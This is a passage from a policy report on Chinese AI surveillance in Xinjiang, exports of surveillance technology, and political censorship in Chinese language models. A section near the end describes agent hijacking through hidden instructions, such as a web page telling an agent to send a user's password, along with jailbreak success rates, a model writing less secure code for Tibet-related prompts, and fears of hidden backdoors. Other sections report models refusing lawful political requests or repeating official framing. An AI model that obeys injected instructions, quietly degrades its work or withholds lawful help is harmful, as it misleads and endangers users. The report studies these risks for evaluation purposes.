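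The platform then checks for behaviour the authorities consider abnormal. Much of it appears to run on simple if-then rules. For example, if the person buying petrol is not the car's registered owner, an officer is supposed to find out why. Other rules apply when a household uses too much electricity, when a phone drops off the network, when someone stays abroad "too long", or when a person's relative gets a new phone number. The app lists 36 types of people for special attention and 51 suspicious internet tools, including WhatsApp. Much of this conduct is legal in China.

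For each flag, the platform sends an "investigative mission" to a local officer's phone, with the person's details and the supposed problem. If the problem is electricity use, the officer asks about it and picks an explanation from a menu: new appliances, renovation, farming, tools with no reasonable domestic use, or no explanation. The officer then decides whether the police should investigate further. When the platform matches someone passing through a checkpoint to one of its lists, the app instructs officers to collect information, hold the person for interrogation, or arrest them immediately. People the police release may still be unable to leave their home district or enter a shopping centre without setting off an alarm.

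According to a woman whom Human Rights Watch calls Aylin, an official phoned her mother and asked how long she had had her phone. When her mother said 11 years, the official accused her of lying and said it was seven. Frightened, her mother bought a new SIM card using her son's identity card and called Aylin with it. Two days later, the authorities detained both mother and son.

### Errors and oversight

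Nobody outside the Chinese government knows how often the platform is wrong. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared it with five systems in other countries and found that it was still expanding, that officials had never disclosed the results of its pilot, and that little was known about any oversight. Human Rights Watch found no formal way for residents to learn what the platform holds about them. China's courts, which acquitted just 418 people in 2024, are unlikely to help them, because the Communist Party controls the courts as well as the police and prosecutors.

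Chinese officials say that their systems target terrorists "with precision". Some arithmetic shows how hard that would be. In 2019 the government claimed to have arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in Xinjiang since 2014. Suppose that all of them were guilty and that they were hidden among the 13 million Turkic Muslims, so that one person in a thousand was a terrorist. A system that caught every terrorist and wrongly flagged only 1 percent of everyone else would pick out:

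13,000 terrorists + about 130,000 innocent people

About ten out of every eleven people flagged would be innocent, and rules about petrol and electricity are presumably much less accurate than this. But these people are errors only if the aim is to find terrorists, and Human Rights Watch doubts that this is a central goal. According to official documents, those "who ought to be taken, should be taken". A government that wants to detain as many as possible of the people it distrusts has little reason to avoid false alarms.

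The platform also depended on a great deal of human work. AI recognised faces and number plates, but Xinjiang had sent 200,000 officials to visit and watch households since 2014, and one complained that colleagues' eyes were red from keeping up with the work it required. AI had not replaced the human enforcers on whom Anthropic's argument depends, although the app helped superiors control them by scoring their work. Sania and colleagues conclude that AI can serve authoritarian ends without being highly capable. This evidence suggests that an American lead in frontier models would not have prevented what happened in Xinjiang.

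### Language models in policing

Better models could still reduce the labour. In *The party's AI*, a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of this in tenders, job postings and state media. Hangzhou announced in February 2025 that its "city brain", which pools data from across the city, had begun using DeepSeek's R1 model. Police in Weiyuan County, in Gansu province, said their own DeepSeek-based platform could analyse suspects' movements to help decide where to send officers. A month later the prison administration in Fujian reported using DeepSeek to map prisoners' traits, communications and family backgrounds to predict their behaviour.

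The government is also paying for models that can process Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean in text, audio and video. Commercial models handle these languages too poorly for the purpose, and companies have little reason to improve them for such small markets. AI already does much of the scanning and deleting in online censorship, but more than 100 job advertisements indicated that companies still need people to make political judgements.

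Most of this evidence is announcements and purchase documents. They are good evidence of what Chinese agencies want but weaker evidence of what their systems can do, because officials have reasons to sound up to date. Ryan and colleagues judge that the use of generative AI in city surveillance is at a relatively early stage.

### Whether police AI reduces unrest

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, tried to measure whether surveillance AI helps a government keep control. They combined 9,267 reports of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with government contracts from 2013 to 2019, including about 28,000 that police and other security agencies had signed with facial-recognition companies. They then compared prefectures, administrative areas that usually consist of a city and its surroundings, from one quarter of a year to the next:

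AI purchases next quarter = β × unrest this quarter + prefecture effect + quarter effect + controls

The prefecture effect removes lasting differences between places, and the quarter effect removes nationwide trends. The estimate of β was 0.20, so when unrest rose by one standard deviation (a common measure of how much something varies), police purchases of AI rose by a fifth of a standard deviation in the following quarter.

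Something else, such as fast economic growth, might cause both unrest and purchases. The economists therefore also made an estimate using only the unrest they could predict from the weather. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, a local thunderstorm can affect whether anyone turns out, but it has no obvious connection with the police budget. This method gave a larger effect, of 0.35 to 0.38.

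Finding out whether the purchases worked was harder, because the police buy most AI in the places with most trouble. Beraja and colleagues asked whether weather that usually favours unrest produced less of it where the police already had more AI. In standard deviations, they found:

effect of favourable weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × (stock of police AI)

The effect was 0.92 at an average stock of AI and 0.69, a quarter less, at one standard deviation above average. The reduction was more than half when the measure counted AI and high-resolution cameras bought together. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference.

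This is the best evidence that surveillance AI suppresses unrest, but it has weaknesses. Although the weather varies randomly, AI purchases do not, and the prefectures that bought AI may also have tightened control in other ways. The economists checked for some of these, such as police hiring, and the estimate barely changed. The basic estimate just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, though it passes with some other sets of controls. Only about a quarter of the recorded events were protests, and the rest were demands and threats. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI.

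They also found that a year after buying AI, police forces hired fewer people and assigned a larger share of recruits to desk jobs, which modestly supports the idea that AI lets a ruler manage with fewer enforcers. In the two years after a company won its first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, it produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49 percent, and its chance of starting to export tripled. Access to police data probably helped, since companies can reuse it to train commercial products. Repression at home may thus have helped make Chinese companies competitive abroad.

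### Who buys surveillance AI, and when

In a second study, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) collected 1,636 export deals from 2008 to 2021 by searching company websites and news reports. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. The data cover facial recognition and "smart city" systems but not language models, because they end before the spread of chatbots.

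Rich countries and neighbours trade more of everything, so the economists compared surveillance AI with other advanced products, such as robots and genomics equipment. China's advantage over other exporters in the likelihood of selling to a given country was 47 percentage points greater for surveillance AI than for those products. Chinese surveillance AI was also 22 percentage points more likely than other Chinese technology to go to autocracies and weak democracies, which the economists defined as countries scoring below 7 on Polity, a scale of how democratic a government is. They found no such pattern in American sales.

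The timing of purchases is more suggestive. When unrest in an autocracy or weak democracy rose by one standard deviation, its chance of buying Chinese surveillance AI that year rose by 7 to 10 percentage points. Purchases had not been rising before the unrest. Mature democracies did not respond to unrest this way, and unrest did not lead autocracies to buy more AI from the United States.

Averages per country give a different impression of China's importance:

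| Buyers | Import deals, all sellers | From China | From the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mature democracies (48) | 18.2 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Autocracies and weak democracies (52) | 8.5 | 2.2 | 0.8 |

Only about a quarter of the deals that less democratic governments and their companies signed were with Chinese suppliers. German companies had 124 smart-city deals worldwide, compared with 158 for Chinese companies. Of the 23 American companies in the data, only IBM, Microsoft and Google had announced limits on such sales. In Xinjiang, the American company Thermo Fisher Scientific supplied the police with DNA sequencers while the authorities were collecting samples from residents on a huge scale.

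Even so, the figures may understate China's role. They count each deal once, regardless of its importance, and they rely on what companies choose to announce. Prices are known for only about 5 percent of deals, but among those, the median Chinese and foreign contracts had nearly the same value, about $22 million.

### Whether the exports cause repression

Countries that bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest also saw the quality of their elections decline. Beraja and colleagues suggest that both may result from a government's decision to tighten control, so they do not treat the pattern as proof that China exports autocracy. Two other findings fit their explanation. Purchases of Chinese weapons followed the same pattern as purchases of Chinese AI, and purchases of American surveillance AI were associated with a decline of about the same size, though with a wider margin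 of error.

The study also reports that only 1 of 21 heavy buyers later became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of 23 light buyers. With so few countries, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about one time in nine.

These results partly support Yoo and Mueller, who doubt that Chinese infrastructure makes governments more repressive unless they already lean that way. In *The Beijing Effect* (2021), the legal scholars Matthew Erie and Thomas Streinz also reject the idea that China simply exports "digital authoritarianism". They describe both a Chinese "push" and a local "pull", with governments in emerging economies asking for Chinese infrastructure and copying Chinese rules because they want economic development and control over their own data.

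Chinese sales of facial recognition may make repression more effective even when they don't make rulers want it more. The technology seems to reduce unrest in China, but no study has yet tested whether it does so elsewhere. It is also unclear from the export data what happens in countries partway to autocracy, because Beraja and colleagues put weak democracies and full autocracies in the same group.

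It is also unclear what buyers would do if China stopped selling. Some would turn to German, Israeli or American sellers, as many already do. Others might find these sellers too expensive or unwilling to supply them. The lack of a link between unrest and American sales suggests that the two countries' products are not perfect substitutes, so a Chinese withdrawal would probably slow some purchases and leave many unaffected.

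### Uganda

Uganda's government wanted more control long before it bought surveillance cameras. Yoweri Museveni has been president since 1986, and parliament abolished presidential term limits in 2005 and the presidential age limit in 2017. In August 2019 the police confirmed that they were buying a $126 million street camera network from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. The government presented the cameras as an answer to a series of high-profile murders.

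That same month *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Huawei technicians had helped Ugandan intelligence officers get into the encrypted messages of Bobi Wine, a singer who had become the leading opposition politician. Huawei denied it. If the report was right, Huawei provided skills that Uganda's officers lacked, in addition to equipment.

In November 2020, during the next presidential campaign, police arrested Wine and protests broke out. Security forces suppressed the protests with gunfire, and more than 50 people died. The police later said facial recognition had helped them track down and arrest more than 836 suspects. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams et al., 2025) cites this figure in describing activists' fears about the cameras.

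Armed men cleared the streets, so the cameras mainly helped police find people later. This could be an important change, because protesters can usually hope to disappear into the crowd and go home, and cameras make that harder. After the 2022 protests against Covid lockdowns, Chinese police even visited the homes of people who had covered their faces and had no contact with officers during the protests. The Ugandan evidence is weaker because it rests on a police claim, and some of those arrests would surely have happened anyway. Uganda is therefore a better example of Chinese technology strengthening an already repressive government than of technology making a government repressive.

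### Hikvision cameras and the bans

Governments in liberal societies bought Chinese surveillance equipment too. Hikvision, based in Hangzhou, is the world's largest maker of security cameras. Its controlling shareholder is China Electronics Technology Group, the state-owned military contractor whose subsidiary supplied the Xinjiang platform. Hikvision's cameras were cheap, and public bodies in Britain, Australia and the United States installed them widely. In early 2023 an Australian audit found more than 900 devices from Hikvision and its Chinese rival Dahua in over 200 government buildings.

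A 2018 US law had already barred federal agencies from buying the two companies' cameras, and in 2019 the Commerce Department restricted American exports to both because of their role in Xinjiang. In November 2022 the Federal Communications Commission largely stopped approving their new models for sale. That month the British government told its departments to stop installing cameras at sensitive sites if the maker was subject to China's intelligence law, which can require companies to help the state. Australia began removing the companies' devices after the audit, and in June 2025 Canada ordered Hikvision to close its Canadian business.

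Governments had two reasons for these bans. A camera on a ministry's network might give Chinese intelligence access to that network, and buying from Hikvision sends money to a company that profited from repression. Neither reason implies that Chinese cameras make British local government less liberal. Beraja and colleagues found no clear decline in elections among mature democracies that bought Chinese surveillance AI, which suggests that courts and laws matter more than who made the equipment. The buyers' dependence on Chinese suppliers was also fairly limited. Replacing thousands of cameras costs money, but other companies make them, and installed cameras keep working if their maker stops selling new ones.

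### Pressure on exiles

The Xinjiang platform affects some residents of liberal societies even when there is no Chinese equipment near them. It classes being "linked to those abroad" as a suspicious relationship, so a phone call from an exile can lead to a police visit to the exile's parents. Human Rights Watch also found that Chinese authorities press Turkic Muslims abroad for their addresses, phone numbers and places of work or study. Police in Xinjiang found WhatsApp on the phone of a man whose wife, Inzhu, lives outside China. He explained that new phones in her country came with the app, and she sent him a receipt as evidence. The authorities took him to a political education camp shortly afterwards.

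Removing cameras from government buildings does not stop this pressure, because it works through relatives in China. Language models may make it worse, because officers who want to follow conversations in Uyghur or Tibetan otherwise need speakers of those languages, which limits how many conversations they can monitor. According to Ryan and colleagues, China is seeking to use its new minority-language systems to monitor speakers of these languages both at home and in countries along the Belt and Road, its programme of infrastructure projects abroad.

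## Political censorship and security flaws in Chinese language models

Chinese law restricts what language models may tell the public. The main rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, took effect on 15 August 2023. Pan and Xu (2026) explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that Article 4 requires AI output to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Under Article 17, providers of services that could shape public opinion or help people mobilise must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before release. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies.

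The Measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do not require a company to censor a model it publishes for foreigners. Foreigners may still get a censored model, depending on how the company complies with the Measures in China.

### From a legal duty to a model's answers

The Measures list forbidden content but leave companies to work out how to build models that avoid it. A company can start by leaving articles about a protest out of the training data, which makes the model less able to answer questions about that protest. The regulator reported that during a 2025 enforcement campaign, the company Baichuan stopped using questionable sources and tightened its rules for collecting web pages. Chinese web text is one-sided even before a company selects from it, because censors have spent decades deleting posts about protests.

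Training on even fairly small amounts of state media can change a model's answers. *'Multi-part case study on China's media'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes an experiment published in *Nature*. The researchers took Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta whose training data included almost no Chinese state media, and trained it further on 6,400 news items scripted by the Chinese state. Its answers were friendlier to Beijing than the original model's nearly 80 percent of the time. The original model called China an autocracy, but after training on 64,000 items the new version described it as democratic.

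A company can also shape a model after its first round of training. Developers everywhere give models examples of good answers and reward similar ones, for instance to teach them to refuse to help build a bomb. The same method can teach a model to refuse questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, or to answer them with the Chinese government's account.

Finally, a company can put a filter on its server, a separate program that checks questions and answers and blocks those it recognises as forbidden. In some of Pan and Xu's manual tests, Chinese services shut down and deleted whole conversations.

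Whether developers censor a model through training or with a filter affects which users abroad encounter the censorship. Training changes a model's weights, so every downloaded copy of an open-weight model has the same tendencies until someone retrains it. A filter runs on the provider's computers, so it does not affect people who run the model on their own hardware, though it may still affect foreign customers of the provider's service. *R1dacted* (2025) traced the censorship in DeepSeek's R1 to the weights, so a filter on DeepSeek's website was not the only cause.

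### Refusals and false answers

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, each in 100 separate conversations. They took the topics from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events that censors had suppressed on social media. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused to answer 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek's 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No American model refused more than 3 percent of the time.

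Users can at least see that a refusal leaves something out, but some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers were "completely inaccurate", meaning they failed to convey the key facts, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models. But the rates for Baichuan's model and ChatGLM were about 8 percent, within the American range, so the evidence of a problem across Chinese models is weaker for false answers than for refusals.

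Pan and Xu considered explanations other than regulation. If Chinese-language training text were the main cause, a model should refuse far more often in Chinese than in English. The models did refuse more in Chinese, but the gap between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. If Chinese models were just less capable or more cautious, they should also refuse questions about less sensitive topics. On 30 topics that people can discuss openly in China, the gap between Chinese and American models shrank considerably. Of the four Chinese models, ChatGLM refused least often. It was the only one that predated the Measures, though its academic origins might also explain its lower refusal rate.

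Regulation is therefore the most plausible main cause, but the study can't prove this because it compares existing models. The study is also partly out of date, because three of the four Chinese models date from 2023 and Pan and Xu wrote their questions in June of that year.

### The same petition in Canada and in China

A high refusal rate can mean that a model is politically censored or just cautious. To distinguish the two, Liu, Yu and colleagues changed one feature of a request at a time in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026). They tested ten models, including four from large Chinese developers: ByteDance's Doubao, a DeepSeek model, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6.

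In one of the researchers' requests, an ordinary citizen asks for help recruiting residents of Ottawa and Calgary to sign a peaceful, lawful petition at the same time in both cities, in support of the Canadian government's campaign-finance rules. A matching request changes only the cities, to Dalian and Xiamen, and the government, to China's. A third version uses two invented towns. Kimi offered a practical framework for organising a petition of this kind in Canada, but declined to help with one in China and pointed to official channels.

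The full experiment covered 18 policy topics. In English, the four Chinese models refused 86 percent of requests set in China, 24 percent of those set in other countries and 28.5 percent of those set in fictional places. The requests were otherwise identical, so general caution can't explain the gap. American models refused 23 percent of the requests set in China and almost none of the others.

Liu and colleagues also varied what the citizen wanted to do. Half of the requests were for help organising other people, and half were for help researching and writing something alone. Half supported the government's policy and half opposed it. The Chinese models' refusal rates, averaged over all three settings, were:

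| The citizen's position | Writing alone | Organising others |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the government | 23.6% | 53.7% |
| Opposes the government | 41.7% | 65.7% |

Chinese models refused 53.7 percent of requests from citizens who wanted to organise in support of the government, while American models refused only about 8 percent. A desire to suppress criticism would not explain these refusals. Earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors tolerate a good deal of criticism and concentrate on posts that could bring people together. People who have learned to assemble in support of a government could later assemble against it. The Chinese models' refusals follow similar priorities, since organising raised the refusal rate by 27 percentage points and opposing the government raised it by 15.

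This result is less certain than the one about settings. Organising raised refusals by 49 points for Doubao, 42 for Qwen and 19 for Kimi, but made no difference for DeepSeek. Liu and colleagues checked whether the models refused more often when a request involved organising of any kind by asking for help with events such as a blood drive. Organising raised refusals of these non-political requests by only 8 points, but with 12 such requests and four models, the difference between this effect and that of political organising could be due to chance.

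A broader comparison was also inconclusive. Liu and colleagues measured how much more often Chinese models refused harmful requests than American models did, and found that this gap was 18 percentage points larger for political requests than for other requests. But when they split the same eight models into two groups of four in every possible way, about a quarter of the splits produced a difference at least that large.

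The Chinese models also refused 42 percent of requests to write criticism that involved no organising. In a separate test, three of the four recognised 95 percent of the time that such requests did not involve mobilising people, so a failure to see the difference does not explain the refusals. One possible reason is that a company that blocks too little risks punishment, which would hurt it much more than blocking too much. Such censorship is cruder than the state's own, which lets some complaints through because officials learn about local problems from them.

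### Censorship without refusal

Models also withhold help without refusing outright, especially in Chinese. When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, the gap in refusal rates between requests about China and requests about other countries fell from 62 points to 18. But the models gave hedged or partial help in about 23 percent of their Chinese answers to political requests, compared with 2 percent in English. Counting those answers as failures to help widens the gap in Chinese to 32 points, still about half the gap in English.

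CAISI, the American government's testing centre, measured the content of a model's answers instead of its refusal rate. It questioned Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, and calculated the share of the Communist Party's talking points that the answers agreed with. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports about 26 percent in Chinese, 7 percent in English and a very small share in Spanish or Arabic. People in Spain who use the model in Spanish would therefore encounter little of the censorship, but those who use it in Chinese could encounter a lot.

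Newer models may rely more on such framing. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested nine open-weight models that can interpret images, seven of them Chinese. They looked for answers that advance the Chinese government's account, such as those calling the detention camps in Xinjiang "vocational training centers". Asking in Chinese roughly tripled the odds of such an answer in both the Chinese and non-Chinese models. Across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, refusals fell while official framing became more common.

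The Qwen generations also differ in size and design, so the trend doesn't show that Alibaba intended the change. Still, the trend means a falling refusal rate is poor evidence of less censorship. Users who get a refusal know to look elsewhere, but a fluent answer that repeats the official account doesn't warn them to.

### True statements that criticise China

In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would write social media posts promoting claims from state influence campaigns. To find out why a model refused, they also gave each model 50 uncontroversial facts and 50 well-documented statements critical of China, such as that the Chinese military violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests. They wrote all the prompts in English and worded the request for each statement in four different ways. The table shows, for some of the models, the percentage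 of responses that contained the statement at full strength.

| Model | Uncontroversial facts | Statements critical of China |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96 | 18 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96 | 41 |
| Kimi K3 | 88 | 24 |
| GLM-5.2 | 99 | 92 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95 | 77 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70 | 83 |

DeepSeek V4 Flash had the largest drop of the 19 models in this comparison. GLM-5.2 barely changed, although its developer, Z.ai, is subject to the same Chinese law. Under an earlier name, Z.ai also developed ChatGLM, which refused least often of the Chinese models Pan and Xu tested. Chinese developers evidently differ in how much they censor their models, at least in English, so a buyer has to test the particular model they are considering.

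The result for Kimi K3 helps to separate the weights from the server. Moonshot's server blocked 55 of the 200 requests about China before the model could answer. The model complied with 24 percent of the 200, or about 48. Even if it would have complied with every blocked request, its rate would have been only:

(48 + 55) ÷ 200 ≈ 52%

That is still 36 points below its rate for uncontroversial facts, so the filter that Quelle and colleagues detected accounts for at most about half of the drop. The rest probably comes from the weights, so a company that ran Kimi K3 on its own computers would probably avoid only part of the censorship.

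### Hijacked agents, jailbreaks and insecure code

Security flaws can affect foreign users who never ask about China. In September 2025, CAISI published tests of three DeepSeek models and four American ones. Some of the tests involved agents, which are models that use tools such as email and a web browser to carry out tasks. An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in something it reads. For example, a web page could contain a hidden instruction to send the user's password to a stranger. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents based on R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model tested, were on average 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

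CAISI also tried jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that a model does something its developer trained it to refuse. With one common technique, R1-0528 responded to 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The Commerce Department used the tests to promote American AI, and Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed that "American AI dominates". That promotion is a reason to look for other evidence, but the gaps are too large to dismiss because of it.

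Later tests by Liu and colleagues give a more mixed picture of jailbreaking. They used an automated search that made up to 64 attempts to reword each request that a model had refused. The requests concerned authoritarian abuses, such as manipulating elections. These preliminary results show the percentage of refusals that the search overcame:

| Model | In English | In Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 87.5 | 57.6 |
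| Kimi K2.6 | 73.6 | 84.4 |
| Doubao | 69.4 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 67.6 | 38.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 63.6 | 60.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15.6 | 38.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.3 | 31.9 |

The Chinese models were easy to jailbreak in English, but GPT-5.5 was nearly as easy, and in Chinese Qwen resisted about as well as Gemini. A model's resistance to jailbreaks seems to depend more on its developer than on its country. Liu and colleagues did not test hijacking, and CAISI's hijacking figure comes from models that are now more than a year old. Companies that build agents on newer Chinese models would need to run new hijacking tests.

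Political censorship and code security may be linked. The American security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned subjects that are politically sensitive in China. Serious vulnerabilities appeared in 19 percent of its programs when the prompt mentioned no such subject, and in 27 percent when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike ran the open-weight model itself, so a filter on DeepSeek's server could not have caused the difference.

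CrowdStrike suggested that political training might have given words such as "Tibet" negative associations that then affected unrelated work. It did not conclude that DeepSeek had deliberately trained the model to sabotage anyone. Even so, an exiled Tibetan group using the model could get worse software than other users, with no sign that anything was wrong. For most foreign companies, which have no reason to mention Tibet in a prompt, the 19 percent figure would be more relevant.

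American officials also worry about hidden backdoors, which are secret behaviours that a developer builds into a model, for example to send users' data to China. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, writes that no solid evidence has ever confirmed this fear. The flaws that CAISI and CrowdStrike found are not evidence of backdoors, since careless training could produce them too. But researchers can't yet read a model's weights well enough to rule a backdoor out. The danger also depends on how people use a model. A model on a computer with no network connection can't send data abroad, but an agent with access to email and company files might be able to.

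### Adapted and hosted versions abroad

Many foreign companies adapt Chinese models before using them, so it matters whether the censorship survives adaptation. CTGT, an AI company in San Francisco, tested one case in July 2026, while the Trump administration was debating what to do about Chinese open-weight models. It used distillation, with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the teacher and GPT-OSS, an American open-weight model from OpenAI, as the student. CTGT then asked both models 152 pairs of questions, each pairing a question about China with one about something similar elsewhere. For example, one pair covered the Great Leap Forward, during which millions of people in China starved, and the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine.

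In *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*, CTGT's founder Cyril Gorlla, writing as cgorlla, reports how four AI models from different developers scored the answers from 0 to 100. Their scores closely matched a sample of human ones. On the main political pairs, the DeepSeek teacher model's scores for the Chinese and non-Chinese questions differed by 45 points. Every student stayed within one point of the American model that CTGT had started from. When asked about the detention of Uyghurs, DeepSeek's model claimed there was no evidence that the camps existed, while the student said the evidence showed the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

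This is good news for a bank that wants to learn financial reasoning from a Chinese model, the use CTGT had in mind. The training material consisted entirely of finance problems, with no content that is sensitive in China. Readers of Gorlla's post objected that such material obviously would not pass on censorship. Gorlla replied that the purpose was to test whether the teacher's habits could spread through unrelated material.

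Earlier experiments on "subliminal learning" showed that this can happen. A model that favored owls produced lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists came to favor owls too. But this worked only between closely related models, probably because they had started from the same weights. DeepSeek's model and GPT-OSS did not start from the same weights, so Gorlla expected no transfer. Transfer is more likely in CTGT's next planned test, which pairs a Chinese teacher with a student built on a Chinese model such as Qwen.

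CTGT's result also does not cover two common situations. If a company distils a Chinese model's answers on history or politics, the student model would presumably learn the censored answers directly. A company could also start from the Chinese weights, as the American company Cursor did in building its Composer 2 coding model on Kimi K2.5. Any censorship in the weights then remains unless further training removes it, as Perplexity's retraining of R1 was meant to do.

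Even an unaltered model can behave differently depending on who runs it. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (Arbabi and Kerschbaum, 2026) treats R1 on DeepSeek's website and R1 on Amazon's cloud as separate systems, because a host can add restrictions without announcing them. CTGT had to run DeepSeek's weights itself because OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models, blocked some of CTGT's questions.

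### Political bias in American models

Replacing Chinese models with American ones would not remove Chinese influence entirely. In the *Nature* experiment, researchers also asked several American models the same political questions in Chinese and English. According to Osmonbekov, the Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 84 percent of the time for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 88 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus. The likely reason is that the training data included Chinese state media. Across 37 countries, American models also tended to describe those with less press freedom more favourably when researchers used the national language instead of English.

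American models may also treat repressive governments more gently in English. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten models, nearly all American, by requesting flyers and poems that criticised governments and leaders. The board is an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. On average, the models refused 34 percent of requests about countries that restrict political speech and 14 percent of requests about freer ones. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping and fulfilled all five about Donald Trump. The board sent its requests from Australia, where such criticism is legal. It could not determine the cause, which might be the training data, excessive caution or a deliberate restriction.

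American models also differ from one another politically. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures and compared how positive the descriptions were. The results varied between Chinese, Russian, Arabic and Western models, and also among American models on progressive values.

These findings make it harder to treat censorship as a purely Chinese problem, but the two countries' models still differ. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Chinese models refused political requests set in China nearly four times as often as American models did. American developers have no legal duty to protect Xi from criticism, and little of their models' caution is necessary, since Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the Oversight Board's requests for political material. A Chinese developer would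 need the regulator's consent to make its models similarly permissive at home.

### Effects on users' opinions

None of these studies measured whether the answers changed anyone's mind. Quelle and colleagues state that their benchmark measures a model's willingness to help a campaign, not the campaign's effect on beliefs. They cite experiments in which AI-written political messages shifted people's attitudes, but those messages were designed to persuade. An answer that omits a fact or slants a description could have a weaker effect, or a stronger one if users trust the model and don't suspect censorship.

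The effect probably also depends on what people already know. Pan and Xu point out that people well informed about Chinese politics may ask about Tiananmen Square mainly to test the model, and they lose little if it refuses to answer. People who know less may be looking for basic facts, and some of them will run into censorship without having asked about politics. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, it refused to answer, possibly because nearby inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

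## Reliance on Chinese open-weight models and Beijing's draft export controls

Foreign developers keep building on Chinese models despite the censorship, mainly because of the price. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* cites an employee of OpenRouter, a model marketplace, who says Chinese open-weight models cost 60 to 90 percent less than American ones. The start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, and its chief executive says this saves millions. Open weights also let developers retrain a model and keep their data in-house, which suits governments that want a national model but have no frontier laboratory.

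Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) offers five explanations for why Chinese companies release their models openly. The simplest is that the models cost far less to train than American ones, so the companies give away less than it seems. ChinaTalk emphasises that the companies gained trust, brand recognition and users abroad in return for the revenue they gave up. Neither explanation requires a government plan to make foreigners dependent on Chinese models, but dependence can arise without one, and a government can use it later.

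### Downloads, derivatives and traffic

Hugging Face (2026) found that Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads from its site over the year before its spring 2026 report, more than any other country's. According to *The ATOM Report* (2026), Chinese models overtook American ones in cumulative downloads in August 2025 and were more than 400 million ahead by March 2026. Alibaba's Qwen family accounts for many of these downloads. CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) reports that Hugging Face counted about 2.045 billion Qwen downloads in 2026, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's. Alibaba's own total of more than 3 billion is cumulative and includes other sites, such as China's ModelScope.

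Download counts do not measure the number of users, because a company's software may fetch the same file every time it starts a new server. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that models with fewer than 1 billion parameters account for 83 percent of all downloads to date, and that no model released in 2026 is among the 25 most downloaded. Kimi K3, by comparison, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Download counts are therefore poor evidence about who uses China's best models, although they are good evidence about the small, older models built into other people's software.

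Derivatives are versions of a model made by other people. According to Constellation Research (2026), Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen in August 2026, 2.6 times as many as for all of Meta's models, with about 200 more appearing each day. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 (Fortune, 2026), perhaps because it again includes other sites. Neither number is a count of products. One of the largest sources of derivatives is Unsloth, an account that mostly publishes compressed or ready-to-retrain copies of other developers' models.

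OpenRouter's figures come closer to measuring use, because they count tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. In the week to 22 November 2026, OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens, and Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) attributes 111 trillion of them, or 53 percent, to Chinese models. The true share may well be higher. For a week in October, Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* gave these figures, in trillions of tokens:

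172 in total − 86.7 Chinese − 19.0 American = 66.3 unexplained

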